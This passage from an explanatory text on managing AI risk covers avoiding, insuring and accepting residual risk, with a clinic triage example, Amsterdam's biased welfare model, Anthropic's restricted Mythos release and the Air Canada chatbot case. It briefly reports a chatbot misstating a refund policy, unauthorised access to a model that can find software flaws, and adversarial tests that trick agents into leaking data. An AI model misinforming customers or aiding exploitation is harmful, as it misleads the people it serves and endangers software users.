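If the tool's and the nurse's mistakes are independent, the nurse also misses 20% of the urgent messages the tool misses. Both then miss 0.1% × 20% = 0.02% of the 50,000 urgent messages, or 10 a year. If the nurse catches only 40% of the tool's misses, both miss 0.1% × 60% = 0.06%, or 30 a year. A clinic with a limit of ten missed messages a year would meet it in the first case and miss three times that many in the second.

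This can happen even if the nurse is careful, because some messages are hard for everyone. In the invented figures below, a tenth of urgent messages are vague ("still not right, please advise") and the rest name a plain symptom.

| | Plain messages | Vague messages | All urgent messages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number a year | 45,000 | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| Missed by the tool | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Share that the nurse recognises | 85% | 35% | 80% |
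| Missed by both | about 1 | about 29 | 30 |

The nurse recognises 80% of urgent messages overall, but the tool has already dealt with most of the easy ones, and the rest are mostly vague.

Adding safeguards of the same kind makes the error larger. If a second nurse with the same abilities also reads the list, multiplying the reduction factors gives 50 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 2 missed messages a year. Working through the table gives about 19, because the second nurse also recognises only 35% of the vague messages. The clinic might do better with a weaker check that fails for different reasons. For example, an automatic text that evening could ask patients whether they felt worse. If it caught half of the cases the first nurse missed, however badly the patients had first described their symptoms, 15 would remain.

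A safeguard can also fail because of the system it is supposed to check. The nurse may read a message less critically after seeing that the tool has ranked it as routine, an effect researchers call automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with the help of suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. In the main set of 40 mammograms, 12 of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The suggestions were wrong far more often than buyers would accept in a real product, so the percentages don't transfer directly to the clinic. But they show that a reviewer's accuracy without the tool, or when the tool is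 right, is a poor guide to how many of the tool's mistakes the reviewer will catch.

The clinic would have trouble measuring how often the nurse catches the tool's misses, because the vendor's tool missed nothing in 3,000 test cases. The clinic could instead plant urgent messages, especially vague ones, near the bottom of the list and count how many the nurse moves up. The planted messages may be easier or harder to catch than the tool's real mistakes, so the result would be rough, but it would be better evidence than the 80%.

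### Forms of avoidance

Article 9(5) requires the provider's measures to leave a residual risk that is "judged to be acceptable". If no combination of measures achieves that, the provider has to give up at least part of the plan. Avoidance is therefore a range of choices, and for the clinic it might mean:

- no deployment, so that nurses go on reading messages in order of arrival;
- an alternative without AI, such as a form that asks about chest pain, breathing and bleeding and puts any "yes" at the top;
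- restricted access, with only two experienced nurses using the tool;
- a narrower scope, which leaves out children's messages, for example;
- fewer permissions, so that the tool can reorder the list but cannot close a message or answer a patient.

Permissions matter most for agents. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) sets out a framework for organisations that use them. It classifies agents by what they can do without a person's approval, such as making payments, running code or publishing statements in an organisation's name, and reserves the strictest controls for those that can do most. Limiting an agent's access limits the damage if it fails or an attacker takes it over. Khoo and colleagues still expect significant residual risk after an organisation has applied several controls.

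Manage 2.1 asks organisations to consider viable alternatives without AI, including partly automated ones, and to give their risk teams the resources to do so. The resources matter because the vendor will supply test results for its own product, but the clinic will have to run a trial to get any for its form.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to mitigate the risks of a welfare-fraud model for several years before it chose to avoid them. When someone applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and may pass the application to investigators, who can demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), more than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing. From 2019 the city developed Smart Check, a model meant to eventually replace the caseworker's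 first screening. The city hoped to investigate fewer people while finding a larger share of the applications with errors, and projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

The city used all three steps of risk reduction. In the design, it chose a type of model whose reasoning people can inspect, and limited it to 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits. It left out gender, nationality and age. As a protective measure, an employee would check each flagged application before a full investigation, and a different employee would make the final decision. *Researchworthiness*, the model's official public entry in the Algorithm Register, adds that the city wrote work instructions and trained staff to keep them from trusting the model too much.

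The developers trained Smart Check on about 3,400 past investigations and then ran it on real applications from 2021 and 2022. Experts reinvestigated the flagged cases, with no consequences for the applicants. The city measured bias as the share of each group that was wrongly flagged. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* found that, by this measure, people without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. The city also tested its caseworkers and found the opposite pattern, with caseworkers more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

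To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. It gave less weight to non-Western applicants whose cases had deserved investigation and more weight to those whose cases had not, and did the reverse for Western applicants. This weakened the link the model had learned between errors in an application and characteristics common among non-Western applicants. On the earlier test data, the gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared. But this mitigation also widened the gap between parents and people without children, which the city had not checked for.

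In mid-2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the corrected model. It flagged more people than the caseworkers' process had and was hardly any better at finding applications that deserved investigation. Bias also returned in the opposite direction, as women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch applicants.

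Lighthouse Reports has a plausible explanation for the extra flags. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of applicants. Smart Check flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. As a rough calculation, suppose that half of the training cases and 7% of real applicants deserve investigation, and that such cases look alike in both groups. In the training data, a score of 0.56 means odds of 0.56 to 0.44, or about 1.27 to 1. The starting odds are about 13 times lower among real applicants (7 to 93 instead of 1 to 1), so an applicant with that score has odds of roughly 0.1 to 1, or about a 9% chance of deserving investigation. A higher threshold could have fixed the extra flags, but the reversed bias is harder to explain.

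Some of the team wanted another year to improve the model, but in November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the project. He later said that he would have found a biased pilot very hard to justify. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on consultants.

In March 2022, before the pilot, the Participation Council, which advises the city on behalf of welfare recipients, had recommended stopping. It argued that the experiment affected people's fundamental rights and was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city had treated bias as a risk to reduce, but the council objected to the activity itself. Its argument would have applied even to an accurate model, so it didn't depend on the pilot's results.

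### The release of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic, the US company that develops the Claude models, restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview instead of abandoning it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the model as able to find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. This ability could help defenders repair software, but also help attackers break into it. Anthropic decided against general release and offered the model to selected organisations under terms that limited its use to cybersecurity.

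The first partners named in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access to the model. As evidence of the danger, Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. The company would release the model more widely only with safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs, and it planned to try these first on a less capable model.

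Anthropic's frontier safety framework did not require this decision, as the system card states in a footnote, and the card rates the catastrophic risks that the framework covers as low. The restriction applied only to outsiders. Anthropic's staff had been using an early version since 24 February, after a 24-hour internal review of whether it might damage the company's systems.

Restricting access reduces the number of people who could misuse a model, but it depends on keeping everyone else out. Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) describes how a handful of people in a private online forum reportedly got into Mythos on the day of the announcement, though they had reportedly not used it for cybersecurity purposes. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems. The company would have avoided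 this weakness if it had never deployed the model to partners and suppliers.

Anthropic soon loosened the restriction. On 2 June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It also wrote there that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer yet had safeguards robust enough for general release. A week later it released Fable 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Fable 5 is the same underlying model as the new Mythos 5, with added safeguards that pass risky requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, remained limited to a small group.

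Anthropic moved from avoiding the risk of general release to mitigating it with a protective measure. Fable 5 still has the dangerous abilities, so a request that gets past the safeguards would reach the full model. The company chose to reroute too many requests to the weaker model at first, accepting that these would include some legitimate scientific and security work.

### What avoidance leaves in place

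People who worked on Smart Check object that dropping the model did not allow the city to avoid bias. The city went back to caseworkers whose decisions its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, told the reporters that stopping was "a bit like no decision". Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, asked why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than human staff, whose bias nobody had tried to correct systematically.

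This is a good argument for comparing the two processes, though not necessarily for keeping the model. The pilot had given the city little reason to think that Smart Check was fairer or more accurate than its staff. It is also unclear how well the city could compare the two processes. Lighthouse Reports says that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, making a direct comparison impossible, but according to the Pulitzer Center's account, a person reviewed the same applications in parallel. Amsterdam promised a report on bias among its caseworkers but has postponed it several times. Without that report, residents cannot tell how much harm the older process does, or whether the city has reduced it.

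The comparison should also include options other than the model and the old process. Elisabeth IJmker, a city council member, asked whether the money could have paid for more staff to contact people in person. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, suggested an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied.

For Mythos, avoiding the risk meant that defenders without access could not use the model to find flaws. Anthropic reported in June that its first partners, about 50 organisations, had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. It also estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would eventually need the most advanced tools. It had to weigh the benefits of wider access against the attacks that an unrestricted release might have made possible. It expected many other companies to have similar models within six to twelve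 months, perhaps without safeguards, so restricting Mythos could at most give defenders a head start.

The clinic can compare the delays to urgent messages with and without the tool. If reading messages in order of arrival delays 200 urgent ones a year, and using the tool with one nurse's second check delays 30, rejecting the tool would delay 170 more a year.

The total doesn't show who bears the risk. If reading messages in order of arrival delays plain and vague ones at the same rate, about 20 of the 200 delayed messages are vague. With the tool, about 29 of the 30 are. Patients who describe their symptoms badly would be worse off, even though patients as a whole would be much better off. If the clinic could recognise vague messages by a simple rule, such as the absence of any named symptom, it could keep them out of the tool's scope and have nurses read them in order of arrival. About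 20 vague messages and one plain one would then be delayed. The clinic would still be over its limit, but neither group would be worse off than without the tool.

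## Transferring risk through contracts and insurance

Transferring risk moves only the financial loss. If the clinic's tool and the nurse who checks it together miss 30 urgent messages a year, they will still miss 30 after the clinic buys insurance. This is why product-safety standards do not count transfer as reducing risk. The clinic also usually still owes its patients a duty of care.

Insurance can benefit injured patients because an insurer could pay a large award in full, while a small clinic might go bankrupt before paying it. NIST suggests that organisations review their insurance policies, warranties and contracts for legal or oversight requirements on transferring risk. Without this review, an organisation may find out only after an accident that it never transferred the risk.

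### Who pays under a contract

A warranty is a promise about the product, for example, that it will work as its manual describes. An indemnity is a promise to cover a particular kind of loss, often the cost of a claim by a third party. A liability cap is the most that one side will have to pay the other, whatever the loss.

Suppose the clinic pays its vendor $100,000 a year under an invented contract with three main terms:

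- If the tool does not work as the manual describes, the vendor will repair it or refund the year's fee.
- The vendor will indemnify the clinic against patients' claims caused by a fault in the tool, provided that nurses read every message on the day it arrives.
- The vendor will pay no more than three times the annual fee, or $300,000, for all claims in a year.

The clinic also has a liability policy. The clinic pays the first $50,000 of each claim (the deductible), and the insurer then pays up to $1 million.

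The tool ranks a message from a patient with sepsis as routine. The patient loses a leg, and the claim settles for $2 million. The warranty barely helps, since a refund of the fee would cover a twentieth of the settlement. If the vendor's indemnity pays before the insurance does, the rest of the bill divides as follows:

| What happens | Vendor pays | Insurer pays | Clinic pays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
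| The indemnity and the insurance both apply | $300,000 | $1,000,000 | $700,000 |
| The policy excludes claims involving AI | $300,000 | nothing | $1,700,000 |
| Nurses did not read the message that day | nothing | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Both of these problems arise | nothing | nothing | $2,000,000 |

Even in the best case, the clinic pays seven times the annual price of the tool. The vendor based its cap on its fee, which is unrelated to the cost of an injury. The cap also covers the whole year, so the clinic would recover nothing more from the vendor if a second patient made the same claim that year.

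The indemnity applies only if nurses read every message the same day, and this condition excludes the clinic's most likely serious claims. When nurses meet it, a wrong ranking delays a message by a few hours. Long delays happen on busy days when nobody reaches the bottom of the list, and on those days the vendor owes nothing.

An indemnity also depends on the vendor's ability to pay. If 200 clinics have signed the same contract, the vendor has promised them up to $60 million a year. A fault that affected all of them could bankrupt a vendor with $5 million in assets, leaving an average of $25,000 for each clinic.

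Some large AI companies offer more generous terms for particular claims. In 2023 Microsoft promised to defend business customers against copyright claims over the output of its Copilot assistants if they used the product's built-in filters. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic has disclosed uncapped indemnities. These protect its customers better but leave Anthropic with a liability of unknown size. The company's insurance had already failed to cover all of a $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

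### What the law does not let a company transfer

Patients never signed the clinic's contract with the vendor, so the cap does not limit what they can claim from the clinic. The contract only determines how much the clinic can recover from the vendor. Similarly, a vendor can agree to keep records or run tests for a customer, but if the law places that duty on the customer, the regulator will still hold the customer responsible.

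A Canadian case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), shows how this applies to a chatbot. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket. Its answer linked to the airline's actual policy, which did not allow refunds after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets, travelled, and then applied for the reduction, which Air Canada refused.

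Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal read this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected it. The tribunal held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, that Air Canada was responsible for everything on the site, and that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of it against another. It found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

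The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions do not bind other courts. The case also left open whether a clear disclaimer would have protected the airline, which referred to its contract terms but did not supply the relevant part. Still, a company that gives its customers a chatbot should expect to be held responsible for what the chatbot tells them, regardless of who built it.

Some laws prevent a company from limiting its liability even by agreement with the person harmed. Under the UK's Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, for example, a business cannot use a contract term to escape liability for death or injury caused by its own negligence.

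The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies a similar rule to software, including AI systems, which it expressly counts as a product. It is due to apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person can claim from the manufacturer without proving negligence, but must show that the product was defective and caused the damage. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and may presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Article 15 prevents manufacturers from using a contract to exclude or limit this liability towards the injured person.

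If the clinic were in the EU, the patient with sepsis could therefore claim the full $2 million from the vendor, despite the cap. The patient would still have to show that the tool was defective, meaning that it lacked the safety people are entitled to expect. A single missed message might not be enough to show this if the tool has a known miss rate of one in a thousand.

The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised harm to mental health), damage to private property and loss of personal data files. It does not cover purely financial losses or discrimination. An EU traveller who overpaid for a ticket because of a chatbot, as Moffatt did, would have to rely on other law.

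### What insurers are excluding

Until recently, most liability policies did not mention AI, so a policy may cover a loss involving AI because nothing in it excludes one. The insurance industry calls this "silent AI". In *Arising Out of AI?*, Lyons (2026) compares it to the "silent cyber" problem of twenty years ago, when insurers discovered that ordinary policies were covering hacking losses they had never priced. They responded by adding exclusions and began selling separate cyber policies.

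Verisk, a US company whose Insurance Services Office drafts standard policy wording, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Carrier Management (2026) describes them:

| Form | What it removes from cover if generative AI is involved |
| --- | --- |
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, from a general liability policy |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only, from a general liability policy |
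| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, from cover for products and completed work |

"Personal and advertising injury" includes wrongs such as defamation. An insurer worried mainly about chatbots defaming people could therefore use CG 40 48 to exclude those claims and still cover physical injuries.

The definition of generative AI is broad. According to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, it includes any machine-based model trained on data "with the ability to create content or responses". A model with that ability is covered by the definition even if the customer uses it for something else. If the clinic's vendor built its tool on a general-purpose language model, an insurer could argue that the exclusion applies even though the tool only ranks messages. The clinic would reply that a ranking is not content. As of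 July 2026, no leading court case had settled how to read the new exclusions.

Other insurers have sought wider wording. W. R. Berkley, a US insurer, has an "absolute" exclusion for policies covering company directors, professional errors and the management of other people's money. It reportedly applies even when a customer fails to spot AI-generated content from someone else. aicentral's *The coverage gap* quotes proposed Berkley wording that would bar claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI. This kind of exclusion would concern the clinic more than Verisk's, because a claim over a late diagnosis would normally come under its malpractice policy. If that policy had such broad wording, the insurer could refuse a claim even if the nurse's mistake had done more harm than the tool's.

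It is harder to tell how many customers have lost cover. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* cites a report by The Information that Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI-related damage from general liability policies. The regulators approved more than 80% of the requests, and some exclusions took effect as early as January. But approval does not show how often insurers use the exclusions. AIG told the Illinois regulator that it had "no plans to implement" the ones it had filed. Joe Lam, who helped write Verisk's forms, did not know in July how many insurers were adopting them. In September, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported that most insurers' policies still did not mention AI.

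An insurance policy that does not mention AI may not pay for the losses AI causes. *Gallagher Re*, an article about a report by the reinsurance broker of that name, reports that product liability insurance may cover physical harm from AI but not discrimination or financial loss. Many companies that use AI therefore have no cover for financial loss, defamation or leaked data caused by its output. Other policies may fill some of the gaps. The law firm Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage Maximizing Insurance for AI Risks Amid Emerging Exclusions* (2026) suggests that cyber or property insurance may pay when an AI failure interrupts a business, and that directors' insurance may pay when a company has exaggerated what its AI can do. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and found that some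 losses are expressly insured, some are expressly excluded, and others depend on the wording of older policies.

A buyer therefore has to ask about particular losses, because "Are we insured for AI?" is too broad to have a useful answer. The clinic's broker, for example, should be able to find out whether the malpractice policy would pay if the tool ranked a septic patient's message as routine. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned in October that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Brokers have an interest in selling cover, but the dispute over what counts as a "response" suggests that Doyle is right.

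### One fault, many claims

Insurers can tolerate mistakes that affect different customers at different times, but they fear a single fault that produces many claims at once. Lyons gives the example of a badly calibrated AI vision system on a production line, which could pass a whole run of defective goods before anyone noticed. The manufacturer would then face thousands of identical claims, whereas a human inspector might have let through one bad unit.

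The danger is greater when many companies use the same model. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 clinics, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million claim in any year. It expects to pay $10 million a year on average, so it charges each clinic $12,000 and collects $12 million.

If the clinics use unrelated tools and their claims are independent, the total stays close to the average. Fewer than one year in 500 would bring more than 20 claims. If they all use the same model, and the only risk is a fault in that model, there are no claims in 99 years out of 100. In the other year all 1,000 clinics claim, and the insurer owes $1 billion, or more than 80 years of premiums. Claims average $10 million a year in both cases, but the insurer needs far more capital in the second.

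Insurers usually make their losses more predictable by adding customers. But here, each new customer with the same model adds $1 million to the worst year. The insurer could limit its total payout for any one model, or spread its business across clinics that use different ones. Both options require the insurer to know which model each clinic depends on, and a clinic may not know whose model its vendor uses.

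### Cover that depends on testing

Some insurers sell cover for this gap. Munich Re, a German reinsurer, has insured AI developers' performance guarantees since 2018. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, began offering cover from insurers at Lloyd's of London for losses caused by underperforming AI tools. Armilla first assesses how well the tool performs, and the cover applies if performance later falls below the assessed level. If the assessment found that the clinic's tool missed one urgent message in 1,000, this kind of policy might pay after the rate rose to one in 200. The clinic would still bear the cost of misses up to the original rate.

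The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a US startup, links insurance to its own standard, AIUC-1. Published in 2025, the standard sets requirements for AI agents on security, safety, reliability, data protection and accountability. An independent auditor checks the controls of the company seeking certification, and testers repeatedly try to make its agent fail, for example by tricking it into revealing private data. The results help insurers decide whether to cover the agent and at what price. ISO/IEC 42001 instead certifies how an organisation manages AI, so a certified organisation can still have an agent that is easy to trick.

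Linking certification to insurance gives the tester a financial reason to find faults if it pays part of any later claims. If other insurers pay those claims in full, a tester that earns money from certification has more reason to pass its customers than to fail them. The test limits described earlier also apply. By the rule of three, an agent that completes 300 independent, representative test tasks without a failure could still fail up to 1% of tasks, or 1,000 in 100,000.

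### Whether insurance makes AI safer

Economists call the tendency to take less care when someone else will pay for the consequences "moral hazard". Suppose the automatic evening texts to patients would cost $40,000 a year and halve the clinic's 30 missed messages, each of which costs an average of $5,000 in compensation.

Without insurance, the texts would save the clinic $75,000 in compensation, so they are worth buying. With full insurance at a fixed premium, they would save it nothing. Even if the clinic paid a fifth of every claim, it would save only $15,000 and still have no financial reason to send them. It would have to pay more than half of every claim before the savings covered the cost of the texts.

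An insurer can restore the incentive through its premiums. If it took $60,000 off the premium of any clinic that sent the texts, the clinic would gain $20,000 a year and the insurer $15,000, and 15 fewer patients would wait too long. It could also make the texts a condition of cover. Insurers have long done this for physical dangers. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, sent engineers to inspect the boilers it insured.

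This works only if the insurer knows which precautions prevent losses and can check that customers take them. Boiler inspectors had records of past explosions and could see rust. AI insurers have little loss history, as Lyons points out, and the model a customer uses may change between renewals. Insurers also base their prices on expected claims, and not every injury leads to a claim. If only one in five harmed patients filed a claim, the insurer would have much less reason to pay for the evening texts.

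Evidence from car insurance shows that moral hazard can increase deaths. Cohen and Dehejia studied US states from 1970 to 1998 in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (2004). They found that wider car insurance coverage increased traffic deaths, and that laws reducing drivers' liability for accidents increased them by about 6%. Drivers risk their own lives as well as other people's money, so one might expect them to be more careful than a company whose AI harms only strangers. But a company has a reputation to protect and may face a regulator. AI insurance is too new for a comparable study.

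Insurers can also make a risk worse by covering something they don't understand. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy website, says that before the 2008 financial crisis insurers guaranteed complex mortgage products they could not properly assess. The guarantees made those products more attractive to investors and helped spread them around the world. The essay recommends that insurers demand good risk management from AI companies instead of excluding AI completely.

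In *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, Allen (2026) also wants a stronger insurance market, because he thinks the lack of cover will discourage companies from using AI. But a company that knows its policy excludes AI accidents has more reason to prevent them, because it would have to pay for them itself. A clinic that wrongly believes it has cover will take no more care than an insured one, and its patients may get no compensation.

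Neither argument for insurance works well for the rarest and largest losses. Anthropic warned investors in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before its planned public share sale, that its insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, 2026). Anthropic also said that even the insurance industry as a whole might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe AI incident (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026). Companies list every risk they can think of in such filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is not an estimate of how likely such an incident is.

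The price of insurance would also be a poor guide to losses of that kind. EU rules require insurers to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200, so an insurer could meet them without being able to pay for a disaster expected once in 1,000 years. The developer also cannot lose more than it owns. An accident costing $10 billion and one costing $1 trillion would both wipe out a company worth $10 billion, so it has no stronger financial incentive to prevent the larger one.

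Nuclear power raised the same problem in the 1950s, when private insurers would not cover the full cost of a reactor accident. Under the US Price-Anderson Act of 1957, as later amended, each operator buys the private insurance available, all operators share the costs above that amount, and the law caps their total liability. Congress decides what to do about any damage beyond the cap. AI developers have no such pool, so after a large enough accident, the people harmed, or taxpayers, would bear the costs that the developer and its insurers could not pay.

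## Accepting the risk that remains

People may still come to harm after an organisation has reduced a risk, narrowed its plans and bought insurance, so someone has to decide whether to go ahead. At the invented clinic, the remaining risk is that the tool ranks an urgent message as routine and the nurse also overlooks it. Suppose the clinic now sets its limit at 20 of these missed messages a year, instead of the ten used earlier. It stays within the limit if the nurse catches 80% of the tool's mistakes, which leaves 10, but exceeds it if the nurse catches only 40%, which leaves 30. The automatic evening texts would halve the 30 to 15, which is within the limit.

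### Acceptance as a decision

Accepting a risk can look the same from the outside as ignoring it. Two clinics could each miss 15 urgent messages a year, but in one the medical director has studied the figure and agreed to it, while in the other nobody has counted. Their patients fare equally well at first. If the number rises to 40, though, only the first clinic has an earlier figure to compare it with, and only its patients can find out who accepted the risk and why.

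The first clinic's record might look like this:

| Entry | What the clinic writes |
| --- | --- |
| Risk | The tool and the nurse both overlook an urgent message, and nobody acts on it until the next day |
| Estimate | About 15 a year, or 21 if the evening texts catch 30% of the remaining cases instead of half |
| Limit | An average of 20 a year, set before the clinic saw any test results |
| Reason | Without the tool, nurses leave about 200 urgent messages until the next day |
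| Conditions | Adults' messages only; no more than 50,000 urgent messages a year; a nurse rereads the low-ranked messages; the texts go out every evening |
| Decision-maker | The medical director, who took no part in buying the tool |
| Expiry | After six months, or sooner if the vendor changes the model |

If the record gave only the figure of 15, the director would not know that meeting the clinic's limit depends on enough patients answering a text message. With both figures, the director might accept the risk for six months and ask the staff to measure the response rate.

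NIST's AI Playbook suggests documenting roles, responsibilities and "delegation of authorities", but leaves organisations to decide how senior the person accepting a risk should be. NIST's 2018 guidance on the security of federal information systems is stricter. A named senior official must accept the risk and cannot delegate that decision. The official also sets the terms of the authorisation and either an end date or a schedule for renewing it. If there is an end date, the clinic has to stop using the tool or decide again, rather than go on using it because everyone has forgotten about the decision.

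Someone other than the person who accepts a risk should also check it. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models divides the work into four responsibilities: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance (European Commission, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, 2026). At the clinic, the medical director could own the risk, the board could oversee the director, a quality nurse could keep the figures, and a doctor from another clinic could check them. US federal agencies record their acceptance of a risk through waivers, which let them use an AI system without a safeguard they would normally need.

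### What to record and whom to tell

In Manage 1.3, NIST asks organisations to plan and document their response to each high-priority risk, even if they decide to accept it. A clinic that accepts a serious risk should therefore document its response as fully as one that reduces the risk. NIST also suggests naming the teams responsible for the response, storing the documents securely where the relevant staff can access them, and writing down the procedure for accepting risks.

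Manage 1.4 covers the people outside the organisation who buy or use the system. The Playbook recommends marking each residual risk as accepted, transferred or subject to minimal mitigation, and setting up a procedure for disclosing it to these people. Disclosure lets buyers know that a transferred risk still exists. Buyers and users should also receive the requirements for safe operation, the known limitations and any suggested warning labels.

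A vendor would help the clinic more by giving the 0.1% upper bound and naming the groups that nobody tested, such as relatives, than by writing that its tool "may occasionally misclassify messages", which would tell the clinic almost nothing. The clinic could then work out that it might face 50 misses a year before the nurse's check, and a small practice with 2,000 urgent messages a year could work out that it might face two. The vendor cannot accept the risk for both, because the same miss rate could be tolerable at one and not at the other.

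The clinic also needs to tell its nurses that the tool handles vague messages badly, and its patients that software ranks their messages and that they should phone if nobody has answered by evening. These warnings cannot make an unacceptable risk acceptable. *Risk Management for High‑risk AI Systems* (2026), a guide from the German engineering association VDE, explains that under EU rules the provider of a high-risk system first judges whether the overall residual risk is acceptable. The provider may sell the system only if it is, and describes the remaining risk in the instructions for use.

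### A limit or a comparison

A numerical limit is the easiest rule to check if people can count the harm. Frontier AI developers usually set thresholds for what a model can do instead. But the clinic has to say whether its limit of 20 missed messages a year applies to the average or to every year. If it misses 15 a year on average, it will miss more than 20 in about one year in 12 by chance. If it averages 30, it will still miss 20 or fewer in about one year in 28, and might wrongly conclude that it had met the limit.

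A limit also treats nearly identical results differently. Keeping vague messages out of the tool's scope would result in about 21 missed messages a year and leave no group worse off than without the tool, but this option would be rejected for exceeding the limit by one message.

The clinic could instead compare the tool with the existing process, which delays 200 urgent messages a year. The tool would pass easily with either 10 or 30 misses. This comparison stops the clinic from rejecting a large improvement because it is imperfect, but the worse the existing process is, the easier the test is to pass. A lower total can also hide worse results for patients who write vaguely. Their missed messages would rise from about 20 to 29 even as the total fell to 30. They would have about nine missed messages if the total were 10, and about 15 with the evening texts. The clinic could therefore require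 the tool to do no worse than the existing process for any group of patients the clinic can identify.

### Risk matrices

A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood on one side and severity on the other. Staff put each risk in a cell. They accept the risk if the cell is green, reduce it if it is amber and stop if it is red. They need only rough estimates, so they can fill in a matrix quickly.

Suppose the clinic's likelihood bands are less than one missed message a year, 1 to 9, 10 to 99, and 100 or more. Then 10 and 30 missed messages a year get the same colour, although 10 is half the limit and 30 is well over it. Meanwhile, 9 and 10 fall in different bands.

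In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), Cox showed that such problems are hard to avoid. A typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of risks. It can also rate a smaller risk above a larger one. In one of Cox's examples, probability and severity both run from 0 to 1, and a two-by-two matrix divides each scale at 0.5. A risk below 0.5 on both scales is "low", and a risk above 0.5 on only one is "medium". Suppose that frequent events are mild and rare events severe, so that probability and severity always add up to 0.75:

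| Probability | Severity | Rating | Probability × severity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.70 | 0.05 | Medium | 0.035 |
| 0.375 | 0.375 | Low | 0.141 |
| 0.05 | 0.70 | Medium | 0.035 |

The risk the matrix rates low is four times as large as either of the others. Every "low" risk in this example is larger than every "medium" one, so using the matrix to decide what to fix first would be worse than choosing at random. The clinic's risks have a similar pattern, with frequent, harmless false alarms and a rare but serious leak.

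Staff can also change a risk's colour by describing the risk differently. If the clinic split its 30 missed messages into four entries by symptom, with seven or eight in each, every entry would drop into the 1-to-9 band. A matrix may still help people sort a long list of risks before they have any data. But once the clinic has an estimate of 30, turning that number into a colour only loses information.

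### ALARP

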